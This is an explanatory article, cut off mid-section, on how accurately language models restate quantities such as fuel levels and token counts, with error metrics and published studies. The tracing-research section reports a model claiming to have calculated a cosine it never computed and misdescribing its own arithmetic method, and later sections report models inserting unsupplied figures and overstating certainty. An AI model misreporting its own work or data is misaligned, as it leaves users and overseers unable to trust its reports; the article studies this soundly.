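# How accurately language models report numerical state, and which way their errors run

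## Numerical state and the text that reports it

Language models often write about quantities that another system tracks, such as the fuel in a game, the stock in a warehouse, or the share of a job that is complete. The number in the text may not match the number in the system. For example, suppose the ship's computer in a space game records fuel at 37%, but a language model narrating the voyage for the player writes that the ship has "barely 10% left".

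The state of a system is everything that is true of it at a given moment, and its numerical state is the part that consists of quantities. The ship's numerical state includes the 37%, its speed, the amount of cargo and the days since it left port. Narration is text that a model writes to describe a state, such as a story, a summary or a report to a manager. Ground truth is the state as recorded by something other than the model, such as a game engine, a log or a clock. Here the ship's computer holds the ground truth, and the narration differs from it by 27 percentage points.

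The comparison needs a record of the state to serve as ground truth, though the record can be imperfect. If a fuel gauge sticks, the comparison shows only how far the model departs from the gauge. If a user had asked for a short story about a ship, with no game behind it, "barely 10% left" would be invented and could not be wrong. The state also changes from hour to hour, so a fair comparison uses the record for the moment the text describes.

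### How a model writes a number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of roughly 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, the company's family of models. In training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document from the text so far. In use, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software around it picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. The same request can therefore produce 37 on one run and 10 on another.

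Models write numbers by the same process as words, and whether "37" takes one step or two depends on the model's vocabulary. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Meta's newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of one to three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen models write one digit at a time. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) illustrate the difference with the number 578 in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. A model with a token for 578 must choose all three digits in one step, while a model that writes digit by digit chooses the 5 first and can leave the 7 and the 8 for later steps, when the 5 is already in the text.

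In the ship's case, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time can no longer write 37 once it has written "1". Earlier words can also narrow the choice. In ordinary prose, a small number nearly always follows "barely", so writing "barely" probably makes the model more likely to write 10 next.

This procedure does not mark where a number came from, so the reader sees the same characters whether the model copied, calculated or guessed the figure. Suppose the model correctly writes that a ship has 37% of its fuel left. The text before it may contain the line "fuel: 37%", which the model only has to copy. It may instead give the tank's capacity as 200 tonnes and the remaining fuel as 74 tonnes, so the model has to divide. Or it may contain no fuel figure, and 37% is just a plausible number for a ship in mid-voyage.

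Even a careful reader can mistake a number that a model calculated for one it remembered. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The components that the model used to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 were also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a table of costs and a list of academic references. In one reference, the model produced the year 1995 by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to a number tied to the year of the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped in the component for a different pair of digits, the year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the model had calculated it. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that silent calculation happens but not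 how common it is.

The reverse also occurs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, describes a model that was asked for the cosine of a large number. The model gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence of any calculation inside it. Asking a model how it got a number doesn't help much either. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, but when asked for its method, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. The text that the model had available when it wrote a number is a better guide to where the number came from.

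### Four routes into the text

The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can use at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, distinguishes it from the much larger body of training text, and gives its size as 1 million tokens for several Claude models. The ship's computer is outside the window, so its fuel reading can inform the narration only if software puts the reading into the window as text.

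Agents often fetch such readings themselves. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request, for instance to search a folder or read a gauge. The result enters the window as more text. An agent with a fuel gauge among its tools doesn't need to guess the fuel level if it calls the gauge.

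A quantity can reach the text by four routes, which differ in what the window contains.

In the simplest case, the context window contains the figure itself. A shop's chatbot receives the line "in stock: 12" along with a customer's question and answers that twelve are left. According to Anthropic, some Claude models receive a line of text after each tool call that gives the number of tokens they have used and how many remain, for example 965,000 out of 1,000,000. The model only has to restate the number, but it can still pick the wrong figure out of several, round the number, or make a mistake when converting units.

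Sometimes the context window contains every change to a quantity but not the total. For example, two card players might tell a chatbot the points after each hand, then ask for the score an hour later. The model must keep a running count. If it writes the tally down as it goes, each update starts from the last written figure, so an error carries into all the later ones. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a Claude agent that plays Pokémon and keeps notes on how many steps it has spent training and how many levels its Pokémon has gained. Anthropic calls these tallies precise but gives no counts from the game to check them against.

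In a long conversation, the original figure may no longer be in the text the model sees. When the window is nearly full, many systems replace the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a practice known as compaction. Suppose someone plans a house move with a chatbot over several weeks and mentions a £1,450 deposit on the first day. The summary may contain "£1,450", "about £1,500", or only the fact that the deposit is paid. The model then has only the summary to work from, so if the summary has the wrong figure, the model can repeat it faithfully and still be wrong. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, and its *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own instructions for the summary when the standard one drops something that a later turn needs.

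The last possibility is that the quantity never entered the context window. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how many minutes they have been talking when the conversation has no timestamps. The model can estimate from the length of the exchange or answer that it has no way to tell. Anthropic points out that a model in training must always guess the next word, which encourages it to make things up, and that further training then teaches it to decline when it lacks the answer. Anthropic compares a model that cannot see how much of its window remains to someone in a cooking contest without a clock.

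A model can use more than one of these routes in the same sentence. In "Fuel is at 37%, enough for four days", it may have copied the percentage from its context window and estimated the days, in which case the two numbers deserve different amounts of trust.

The right fix also depends on how the error arose. The "barely 10%" in the invented voyage could have come about in any of the four ways, and a developer who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which. The game may have shown the model 37% every turn, and the model wrote something else. It may have shown a full tank at the start and then each burn, and the model miscalculated what was left. A summary may have reduced the reading to "fuel running low". Or the game may never have passed on the reading, which is the easiest fault to fix because one extra line of text would supply it.

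### How large the errors are, and which way they lean

The size of a model's errors is separate from their direction. Suppose fuel stands at 37% and two models each report it four times. Model A writes 27, 47, 25 and 49. Model B writes 32 every time. Model A misses by 10 to 12 points each time, but its errors cancel, so its reports average exactly 37. Model B misses by only 5 points, but always on the low side, so averaging more of its reports would not reduce the error. Model B is more useful for a single decision about whether to refuel. Model A may well be more useful for a total built up from hundreds of reports, because Model B's errors would accumulate.

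"The same way" has several meanings, however. In the simplest sense, two errors run the same way if both reported numbers are too high or both are too low. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether the errors make things look better or worse, which depends on the quantity. For example, if the model understates the fuel that the ship has left, the player thinks the situation is worse than it is. If the model understates the fuel that the ship still needs to reach port, the player thinks the situation is better than it is, and may sail on without enough to arrive.

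Errors that all make something look better than it is can have opposite signs. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, describes optimism bias in government projects as underestimating time and cost and overestimating benefits. Averaging those errors without regard to what each number measured could cancel them out and make the forecasts seem unbiased.

The wording of a question can reverse the sign of an error. If a job is 60% complete and a model reports 80%, the error is 20 points too high. If someone asks instead how much remains, the same misjudgement gives 20% instead of 40%, which is 20 points too low. Both answers are too favourable by the same amount. Which direction is favourable also depends on the reader. A low stock count worries a shopkeeper but may please the supplier. When a model reports on supplies it depends on itself, an underestimate is normally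 the alarming error. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes such a case, in which the coding model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens.

Tone can also change how a correct number comes across. "Barely 37% left" sounds worse than "37% left", but a comparison of figures alone will count both as correct.

Reports can also lean towards a particular number. For example, a model might write "about 50%" whatever the gauge shows. Its report is then too high when the tank is less than half full and too low when it is more than half full. If the tank spends equal time at every level, the average error is zero, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict each error from the true reading.

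A single report seldom shows which bias produced it. If the tank is at 37% and a model reports "barely 10%", the error might reflect a pull towards alarm, which suits an adventure story, or a pull towards 10 as a familiar round number. Both would lower the figure. If the tank were nearly empty, at 4%, a pull towards alarm would give a figure below 4, but a pull towards 10 would give one that is too high. A player told 10% would think the ship had more than twice its actual fuel.

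## Measuring errors against the true state

To tell one bias from another, a developer needs many reports, each paired with the true reading for the moment it describes. To test the ship game, the developer would run several voyages and ask the model to report its fuel at many different tank levels.

Before the model writes each report, the developer saves the game engine's fuel reading and the turn number. A reading looked up afterwards may be wrong, because the ship may have burned more fuel by then and the developer may be tempted to choose whichever nearby reading best fits the text. The developer can also replay a recorded voyage up to a chosen turn, or script one so that the tank is at a chosen level at each checkpoint.

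The developer then collects the text and finds the number in it, by hand or with a program. The developer should keep every reply, including those with no fuel figure. The number may need converting before it can be compared with the true value. "74 tonnes left" means 37% if the tank holds 200 tonnes, and "we have burned 63%" means 37% if the tank was full at the start. If the narrator writes "we set out this morning with 41%", the developer should compare that figure with the morning's reading.

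### Error formulas

The signed error is the reported value minus the true value:

error = reported − true

If a model reports 10% when the tank is at 37%, the error is −27 points. The mean of the signed errors shows whether reports are too high or too low on average. The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so it shows how far reports are from the true value on average.

Both measures work badly when the quantities differ greatly in size. Suppose a model reports 1,000 tokens left when it has 2,000, and 100,000 when it has 200,000. It halved the true figure both times, but the errors are −1,000 and −100,000, and the second would swamp the first in any average. The log ratio treats them alike:

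log ratio = ln(reported / true)

The log ratio is the natural log of the reported value divided by the true value. A report of half the true value gives ln(0.5), or about −0.69, and a report of twice the true value gives +0.69, so the two errors cancel out. The corresponding percentage errors, −50% and +100%, would not. The log ratio is undefined when either value is zero, so it cannot be used to score a report about an empty tank.

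Sometimes a model gives a range, such as "between 30% and 40%". Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 20 ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the ranges are too narrow for 90% confidence. Coverage means little without the width of the ranges, because "between 0% and 100%" always contains the true value.

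### Detecting a pull towards one value

Suppose four narrators each report the fuel at the same five moments. Narrator A makes small errors in both directions. Narrator B always reports 10 points too low. Narrator C reports 5 plus half the true value, and Narrator D reports 25 plus half the true value.

| True fuel (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83 | 70 | 45 | 65 |
| 62 | 58 | 52 | 36 | 56 |
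| 47 | 49 | 37 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 35 | 32 | 25 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 20 | 23 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Mean error | +0.2 | −10 | −19.4 | +0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 10 | 19.4 | 9 |

A and D score almost equally well on mean error, but D is 15 points too low when the tank is at 80% and 15 points too high when it is at 20%, so a player running out of fuel would think the tank was about a third full. Mean absolute error shows that D is less accurate than A, but not how D's errors change with the fuel level. B has nearly the same mean absolute error as D but a different fault.

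The pattern appears when the developer fits a straight line to the reports:

reported = a + b × true

The slope, b, is how many points the report rises when the true value rises by one point. For A, the fitted slope is almost exactly 1 and a is close to 0. For B, the slope is also 1, but a is −10, so B understates the fuel by a constant 10 points. For C and D, the slope is 0.5, so their reports change half as much as the fuel.

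When b is between 0 and 1, there is one level at which the report is correct. Setting the reported value equal to the true value and solving gives a/(1 − b). For C this is 5/0.5, or 10, and for D it is 25/0.5, or 50. Above that level the reports are too low, and below it they are too high. If R stands for this level, the line can also take this form:

reported = b × true + (1 − b) × R

The report is then a weighted average of the truth and R. C always writes the number halfway between the truth and 10, and D writes the number halfway between the truth and 50.

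This also explains D's small mean error. The mean error equals (1 − b) times the gap between R and the average true value. The five true readings average 48.8, which happens to be close to 50, so D's mean error is 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. If the developer had tested D only at 35% and 20%, the mean error would have been more than 11 points. A fair test therefore needs readings from the whole range of the tank.

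Five reports are also too few to estimate the slope well. Even for A, whose errors are small, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.73 to 1.27, so the developer could easily miss a mild pull. Fifty reports from one voyage may not help much, because a slip in a running count carries into the later reports. The developer can average the errors within each voyage before comparing voyages, or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole voyages. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), a test of models that explain credit card recommendations, resampled whole cases instead of single claims.

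A slope below 1 does not prove that a particular number attracts the reports. A narrator that cannot see the gauge may sensibly report values near the usual fuel level, which also lowers the slope. Random errors in the recorded readings have the same effect. A developer who suspects that a 50 in the prompt is responsible can test this better by changing it to 20 and checking whether R changes.

The line can also miss a pull towards round numbers, known as heaping, because a narrator that turns 37 into 40 and 62 into 60 still has a slope close to 1. The developer can detect heaping by counting final digits. If the true readings are spread evenly over whole percentages, about 20 of 100 independent reports should end in 0 or 5, and chance would rarely push that count above 28 or so. A count of 60 would be clear evidence of heaping. The developer also needs to count the final digits of the true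 readings, because they may not be spread evenly. If a ship starts with a full tank and burns 5% a turn, for example, every true reading ends in 0 or 5.

### Deciding which numbers are wrong

These formulas work only if the developer knows which number in the text to compare with which number in the record, and that is often unclear. Researchers who study data-to-text systems, programs that turn tables of data into prose, have worked out detailed rules for deciding this. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three crowdworkers mark every error in 21 computer-written basketball stories of about 290 words each. The workers all followed or played basketball, and each had passed a test by finding at least 70% of the known errors in another story. They assigned each error to a category, such as wrong number, wrong name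 or wrong word, and supplied the correction. The researchers kept the majority view. The process cost about $30 a story.

Some of the rules determine how many errors a sentence contains. If a story gives a rebound count as "30-20" and both figures are wrong, that is two errors. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" is harder to count, because Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, while another player, Solomon Hill, had 30 and 6. Either the name is wrong or both numbers are. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, which here means one wrong name. This choice affects signed errors, because the story overstates Williams's points by 16 if the numbers are wrong but contains no numerical error if the name is wrong.

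The protocol compares the text with what really happened, whether or not the system had that information, so a system that correctly guesses a team's next opponent has made no error. The same rule works for a test of fuel reports, as long as nobody takes a correct figure as proof that the model had access to the gauge.

The workers found 418 errors, of which 184 were wrong numbers. In 42 of those 184 cases, one of the three workers did not mark the number, usually, it seems, by oversight. On average, each worker left about one in 13 wrong numbers unmarked. Agreement on the type of error was still good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), calculated after the researchers corrected annotations that broke their rules. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) reports a lower kappa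 of 0.62 on 60 texts about elections, but its annotators disagreed mostly about other types of error, such as misleading context.

Agreement also depends on how closely the annotators have to match. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had three researchers check 240 texts on subjects from weather to mobile phones. Their agreement on incorrect facts, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which has a similar scale to kappa), was 0.81 for the average number of errors per system, 0.55 for the number in each text, and 0.37 for exactly which words were wrong. Some of the disagreement was only about where an error begins, such as whether to mark "5000 mAh" or "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Comparing extracted numbers avoids that problem.

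The developer needs a rule for rounding before scoring starts. Song and colleagues told their judges not to count rounded values as errors, which is reasonable for a weather summary. For the ship, the developer might accept a rounded figure if the true value rounds to it, so that "about 40%" passes for 37% but "about 30%" does not. A looser rule can hide a bias. If every report within 5 points passes, a narrator that always reports 4 points too low gets a perfect score. It is safer to also calculate the signed error for every report, including those that pass.

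Differences in format can be counted as errors even when any reader would accept the number. In Gupta's test, exact text matching counted 2400.0 as a mismatch for 2400.00, although human raters accepted the values. Sundararajan and colleagues told their annotators to accept the decimal comma used in many countries. Converting both figures to plain numbers before comparing them solves most such cases, but not all, because "1.450" means 1.45 in English and 1,450 in German.

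Some texts leave the number out. Sundararajan and colleagues counted these omissions separately from errors. After they repaired 40 badly structured tables, one Llama 2 model's errors fell from 45 to 11, but the number of its texts with omissions rose from 4 to 8. Omissions can also make the measured errors unrepresentative. If a narrator mentions fuel only when the tank is nearly empty, the developer can't measure its accuracy at 80%. The results should therefore include the share of texts that gave a figure.

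Vague wording is harder to score. "Running low" might mean 30% to one reader and 5% to another. Annotators of basketball stories had similar trouble with "led", because the player with the most points may not have had the best game overall. The developer can ask several readers what percentage the phrase suggests to them, or count such reports separately. A developer who chooses the number after looking at the gauge could produce any error they wanted.

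### Extracting values from a narrative

Hand checking is too slow for thousands of reports, so researchers have tried to automate it. One approach extracts values from the finished text and compares them with the original data. Thomson and Reiter tested an early program of this kind on their basketball stories, and it caught only 34% of the wrong numbers. It could compare only facts that the text and the data expressed in the same form. For example, it missed a wrong half-time score because the data gave points for each quarter.

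*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) soon reported better methods from a competition. The automatic entries found between 21% and 78% of the wrong numbers, while a program that highlighted suspicious passages for a human checker reached 86%. These systems predate current language models, which can extract values from much freer prose.

In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) used a language model to turn 1,190 patient records into short clinical reports. Each record had 11 fields, such as age, cholesterol and resting blood pressure. The model checked each report against its record and corrected any missing or contradictory values, then extracted the values from the corrected report. The researchers compared these extracted values with the original record. Categories such as sex had to match exactly, and numbers had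 to be within 0.5 of the original. The consistency score was the percentage of fields that matched.

The average score was 94.61%. In all, 539 records matched in every field, and 55 records, or 4.6%, scored below 90%. Each record has 11 fields, so a record with one mismatch still scores 90.9% and stays above that threshold. The published figures fit 596 records with one mismatch and 55 with two, which means about 5% of all values failed to match even after the correction step.

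The single tolerance of 0.5 is too strict for some fields and too loose for others. A cholesterol level of 289 reported as "about 290" fails. ST depression, a measurement from a heart trace, is usually no more than a few millimetres, so a change from 1.0 to 1.4 could matter to a doctor, but it passes. The score also doesn't record the direction or size of an error. If the true cholesterol level is 289, reports of 290 and 189 each count as one mismatch, so the study cannot show whether the reports tended to be too high or too low. Keeping the extracted numbers and calculating signed errors for each field would show this.

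The model that extracts the values can distort the score too, lowering it by misreading a correct report or raising it by correctly guessing a missing value. Extraction can also miss cases where a report gives the right number but misstates its meaning. Maliha and Kabir print a sample report that describes chest pain of "type 4" as typical angina, although their list of types puts typical angina first and "asymptomatic" fourth. A program that extracted only the 4 would record a match. Checking a sample of the extractions by hand would show how often these errors occur.

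### Language models as judges

A developer can also skip the extraction and ask a second language model whether the report is accurate. This works poorly if the judge isn't given the record. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing would give 0.5. With the document, every judge reached at least 0.775, which still leaves many mistakes.

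Language models have particular trouble judging numerical claims. In *NumPert* (2025), researchers altered the figures in factual claims, and even leading models became much worse at telling which claims were true. Models that grade answers can also err in opposite directions on the same kind of problem. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of three models that graded answers to school mathematics problems. Gemma 2 was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o was too harsh, with a false negative rate of 10%. All the mistakes involved units.

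In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues found that models sometimes flagged harmless rounding as misleading, or reported wind speeds as missing from weather data that contained them. The researchers reviewed samples of annotations and judged about half of the models' to be correct, compared with only 45% of crowdworkers', so replacing the model with a person would not necessarily have helped. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

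Once the number in a fuel report has been extracted, there is little left to judge. A model may be needed to work out that "a bit over a third of a tank" refers to the fuel and means roughly 35%. Ordinary software can then subtract the true level, 37%, with no risk of misjudging the result.

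## Restating figures the model has been given

When the context window contains the true figure, good models now restate it almost without error in short texts, but the wording around it is less reliable.

### Explaining a choice of credit cards

The fullest count of copying errors comes from VERITYGATE, Gupta's test of models that explain credit card recommendations. A solver, an ordinary optimisation program, picks the best one to three cards for a customer's spending and a goal such as cashback. A language model then explains the choice. The solver's output is the ground truth, including figures such as each card's earnings and fees. Gupta used 150 cases, made from 50 spending profiles with three goals each. GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), Llama-3.3-70B (an open model from Meta) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the strongest of the three) each explained every case.

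The prompt made copying easy by including the solver's detailed output and a list of every permitted number, typically 80 to 110 of them, with an instruction not to round or reformat. Each model wrote its explanation as a series of short claims and declared the numbers used in each. A program then checked each declared number against the permitted list.

If a claim failed, the program could send it back once for repair, with a message identifying the number that was not on the list. Gupta also ran the whole test with a shorter prompt that gave only the chosen cards and a few totals.

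| Model | Number errors, first draft | Claims with a number error after repair | The same, with only the totals supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 388 | 97 | 263 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 182 | 84 | 334 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 196 |

Gupta's other results imply that the first drafts contained about 1,200 claims from GPT-4o-mini, 1,600 from Llama and 2,050 from Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini therefore made roughly one number error for every three claims, Llama made one for every nine, and Sonnet made none. The repair pass helped GPT-4o-mini most. Some of the improvement came from making fewer claims, about 930 in total, but the share of claims with a number error also fell to about one in ten.

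The last column shows how much the supplied figures matter. Sonnet made one faulty claim out of about 1,840 when its prompt included the full output, and 196 out of about 800 when it included only the totals.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too high because they include differences in format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00. Gupta does not say how many of the 388 errors were of this kind. In a small check, three people looked at 15 claims that the program had rejected for a number, a name or a source. All three accepted four of them, mainly because the only fault was a trailing zero. The program also rejected any figure from outside the solver's output, such as a claim that one card pays 4% cashback on dining, whether or not the figure was right.

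In other ways the program was too lenient. It checked only the numbers that a model declared, so a wrong figure in the prose would pass if the model didn't declare it. The human check found one similar case, although the unsupported part was a spending category, not a number. The program also didn't check what each number referred to. If one card earns $1,031 and the model attributes that sum to another card, the claim still passes the number check because 1031.00 is on the list. Sonnet's result of zero is therefore good evidence that it rarely invents or rounds figures under strict instructions, but weaker evidence that it never attributes them to the wrong thing.

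### Long lists

Models copy numbers less accurately as the list gets longer. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to copy decimals of about 28 digits into a computer program. With 100 numbers, the models reproduced the whole list in 41% of runs. With 300 or 500, they never did. The average share of numbers copied correctly fell from 63% for lists of 100 to 16% for 300 and 7% for 500. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, copied 100 numbers perfectly every time but typically copied only 73% of a list of 300.

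Many of the long lists stopped early, and about half contained none of the right numbers. The researchers could not rule out that an output length limit had cut some lists short. They tested none of the leading closed models, and few status reports contain hundreds of 28-digit decimals, though a stock list can easily run to 300 lines. A missing line has no signed error of its own, but it makes the list's total too low.

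Strong models also occasionally misstate figures in ordinary summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a Claude summary that mentions "eight metrics" where the source has seven.

### Data that contradict what a model remembers

A model's prompt may give a different value from the one the model learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conflicts make models less faithful to the data in the prompt. They built 2,847 small sets of facts from local Czech and Slovak knowledge. They kept some sets true, made others false by swapping in a different person, place, date or number, and filled the rest with fictional names and details.

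Nine open-weight models judged whether each set was true, false or fictional. In a separate task, they turned each set into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, scored every text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts and labelled the errors.

| Model size | Score, true facts | Score, false facts | Texts with invented information, facts judged true | Texts with invented information, facts judged false |
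|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.73 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.73 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

The large models were best at spotting false facts, but they still restated them almost as faithfully as true ones. The small models scored close to chance at telling true sets from false ones and made far more errors of every kind. Across all the models, false facts lowered the score by only 0.049 points.

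Even that small drop may not be real. The judge, Kimi K3, scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than human raters did and texts about false facts only 0.16 points higher, a gap larger than the drop itself. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the drop at 0.177 points, but its scores matched human ratings less closely. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that disbelief has little effect overall. Their scores cover every kind of error, so they don't show whether disbelief affects numbers more than names.

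In a few individual texts, a model did replace a supplied value with one it remembered. The researchers gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which was fought in 1620, as 2013. Llama 4 Scout, a medium-sized model in this test, wrote 1620 even though its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. In a status report this would be an error, because the report has to match the data supplied. If a space game sets the boiling point of water on some planet at 80°C, a narrator with the same fault would write 100°C.

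This is drift towards a remembered value, and the error can run in either direction. The model's answer of 1620 is 393 years earlier than the supplied date. If the researchers had supplied 1413, the same answer would have been 207 years too late. In terms of the straight line fitted to the fuel reports, the slope is 0 and R is 1620, because the model ignored the supplied date completely instead of moving part of the way from it to the remembered one.

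A firmer instruction did not help. When the researchers told the models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, the average score barely changed.

Training can also lead a model to add figures that nobody supplied. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), researchers trained a model further on financial texts and then had it summarise others. Its quality score fell from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5, mainly because it inserted revenue, cash flow or growth figures that were not in the source. Financial reports usually contain such figures, so the model had presumably learned to include them.

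### The direction of copying errors

None of these experiments reports whether models tend to err high or low when restating figures, and there seems to be no published measurement of this.

The nearest results come from tasks where the model has to work out the number. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how well models count long lists. Once the lists became too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that models often get the size of a negative answer right but leave out the minus sign. This error always makes the answer too high. For example, an account overdrawn by £40 would appear to be £40 in credit, which is £80 too high.

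In both cases, the models got one digit or symbol wrong, and the size of the error depended on where that digit or symbol was in the number. The errors are one-sided, but they don't look like a tendency to exaggerate. If copying errors are similar, they will be rare and sometimes very large, and an average over a few dozen reports could easily miss them.

### Words that stand for size

A narrator can copy the figure 37% correctly but still describe it as "a desperate shortage". *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), which classifies faults in texts about data, separates wrong values from hyperbole and from wording that overstates or understates severity, such as "surge" for a steady increase.

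Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChartInsighter*, counted both exaggerated descriptions and wrong values in the same texts. They gave four models, all now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1), the data behind 20 line charts and asked for summaries. The researchers found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences. About 18 of the errors (9.1%) were cases where a model used a word like "significant" for a fluctuation that was minor compared with the rest of the chart. Only about 6 (3.0%) were wrong values.

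Wang and colleagues explain that wrong values were rare because the summaries seldom included figures that needed calculating. The counts therefore don't show that the models were three times as bad with words as with numbers. The paper also describes the first category only in terms of exaggeration, so its count doesn't measure how often a model played down a large change.

A model and a reader can use the same ordinary word for different amounts. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared the words people and models chose for proportions. People used "most" most frequently for shares of 91% to 100%, while models trained to follow instructions used it most frequently for 51% to 60%.

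A narrator with this habit can reassure or alarm the player, depending on whether it describes the fuel left or the fuel burned. If it writes "most of the fuel is left" when 55% remains, the sentence is true, but the player may imagine a nearly full tank. If it writes "most of the fuel is gone" when 55% has been burned, the player may imagine a nearly empty one.

### Stronger and weaker claims

Models also change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase names the disease as the cause. A similar error in a status report would be changing "the tank may be leaking" to "the tank is leaking".

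Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as newspaper copy and simplified the medical ones for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each new version with its original, with neither labeled, and judged whether one sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

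The models changed the certainty of between 12.5% and 75.3% of sentences, depending on the model and the task. The rate was lowest for simplifying medical sentences and highest for writing news. Most models strengthened statements 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Llama 3.3 was an exception. It did both equally often on scientific text, and on medical text it weakened statements more often than it strengthened them. GPT-5.4-nano was also roughly even on scientific text, but on medical text it strengthened statements three times as often as it weakened them.

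Larger models were not free of the problem. These are the results for several models on the news task, where the last column is the difference between the first two:

| Model | Certainty changed | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
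| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The lean towards certainty is common, but GPT-5.4 weakened statements about twice as often as it strengthened them. News style explains part of the effect. Journalists' own articles changed the certainty of the same findings in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and aims.

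A sentence at either end of the certainty scale can only move toward the middle, which could also make the changes in certainty lean one way. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of very tentative and very confident sentences. On scientific text, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, while the models weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones, so the limits of the scale alone do not explain the imbalance.

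The exact percentages are only roughly reliable because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. In a check with 129 people, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). However, GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human verdict better than a typical person did.

The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. These instructions removed most of the bias towards strengthening or weakening, but many distortions remained. In news writing, distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and strengthening became about as common as weakening. Repeated paraphrasing can bring the bias back, at least in medical text (see the section on repeated summaries).

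### Broader conclusions

A summary can also exaggerate a result by leaving numbers out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe a trial in which a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary contains no figures, so there is no signed error to calculate, but its claim is broader than the trial's finding.

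Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, moved a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors.

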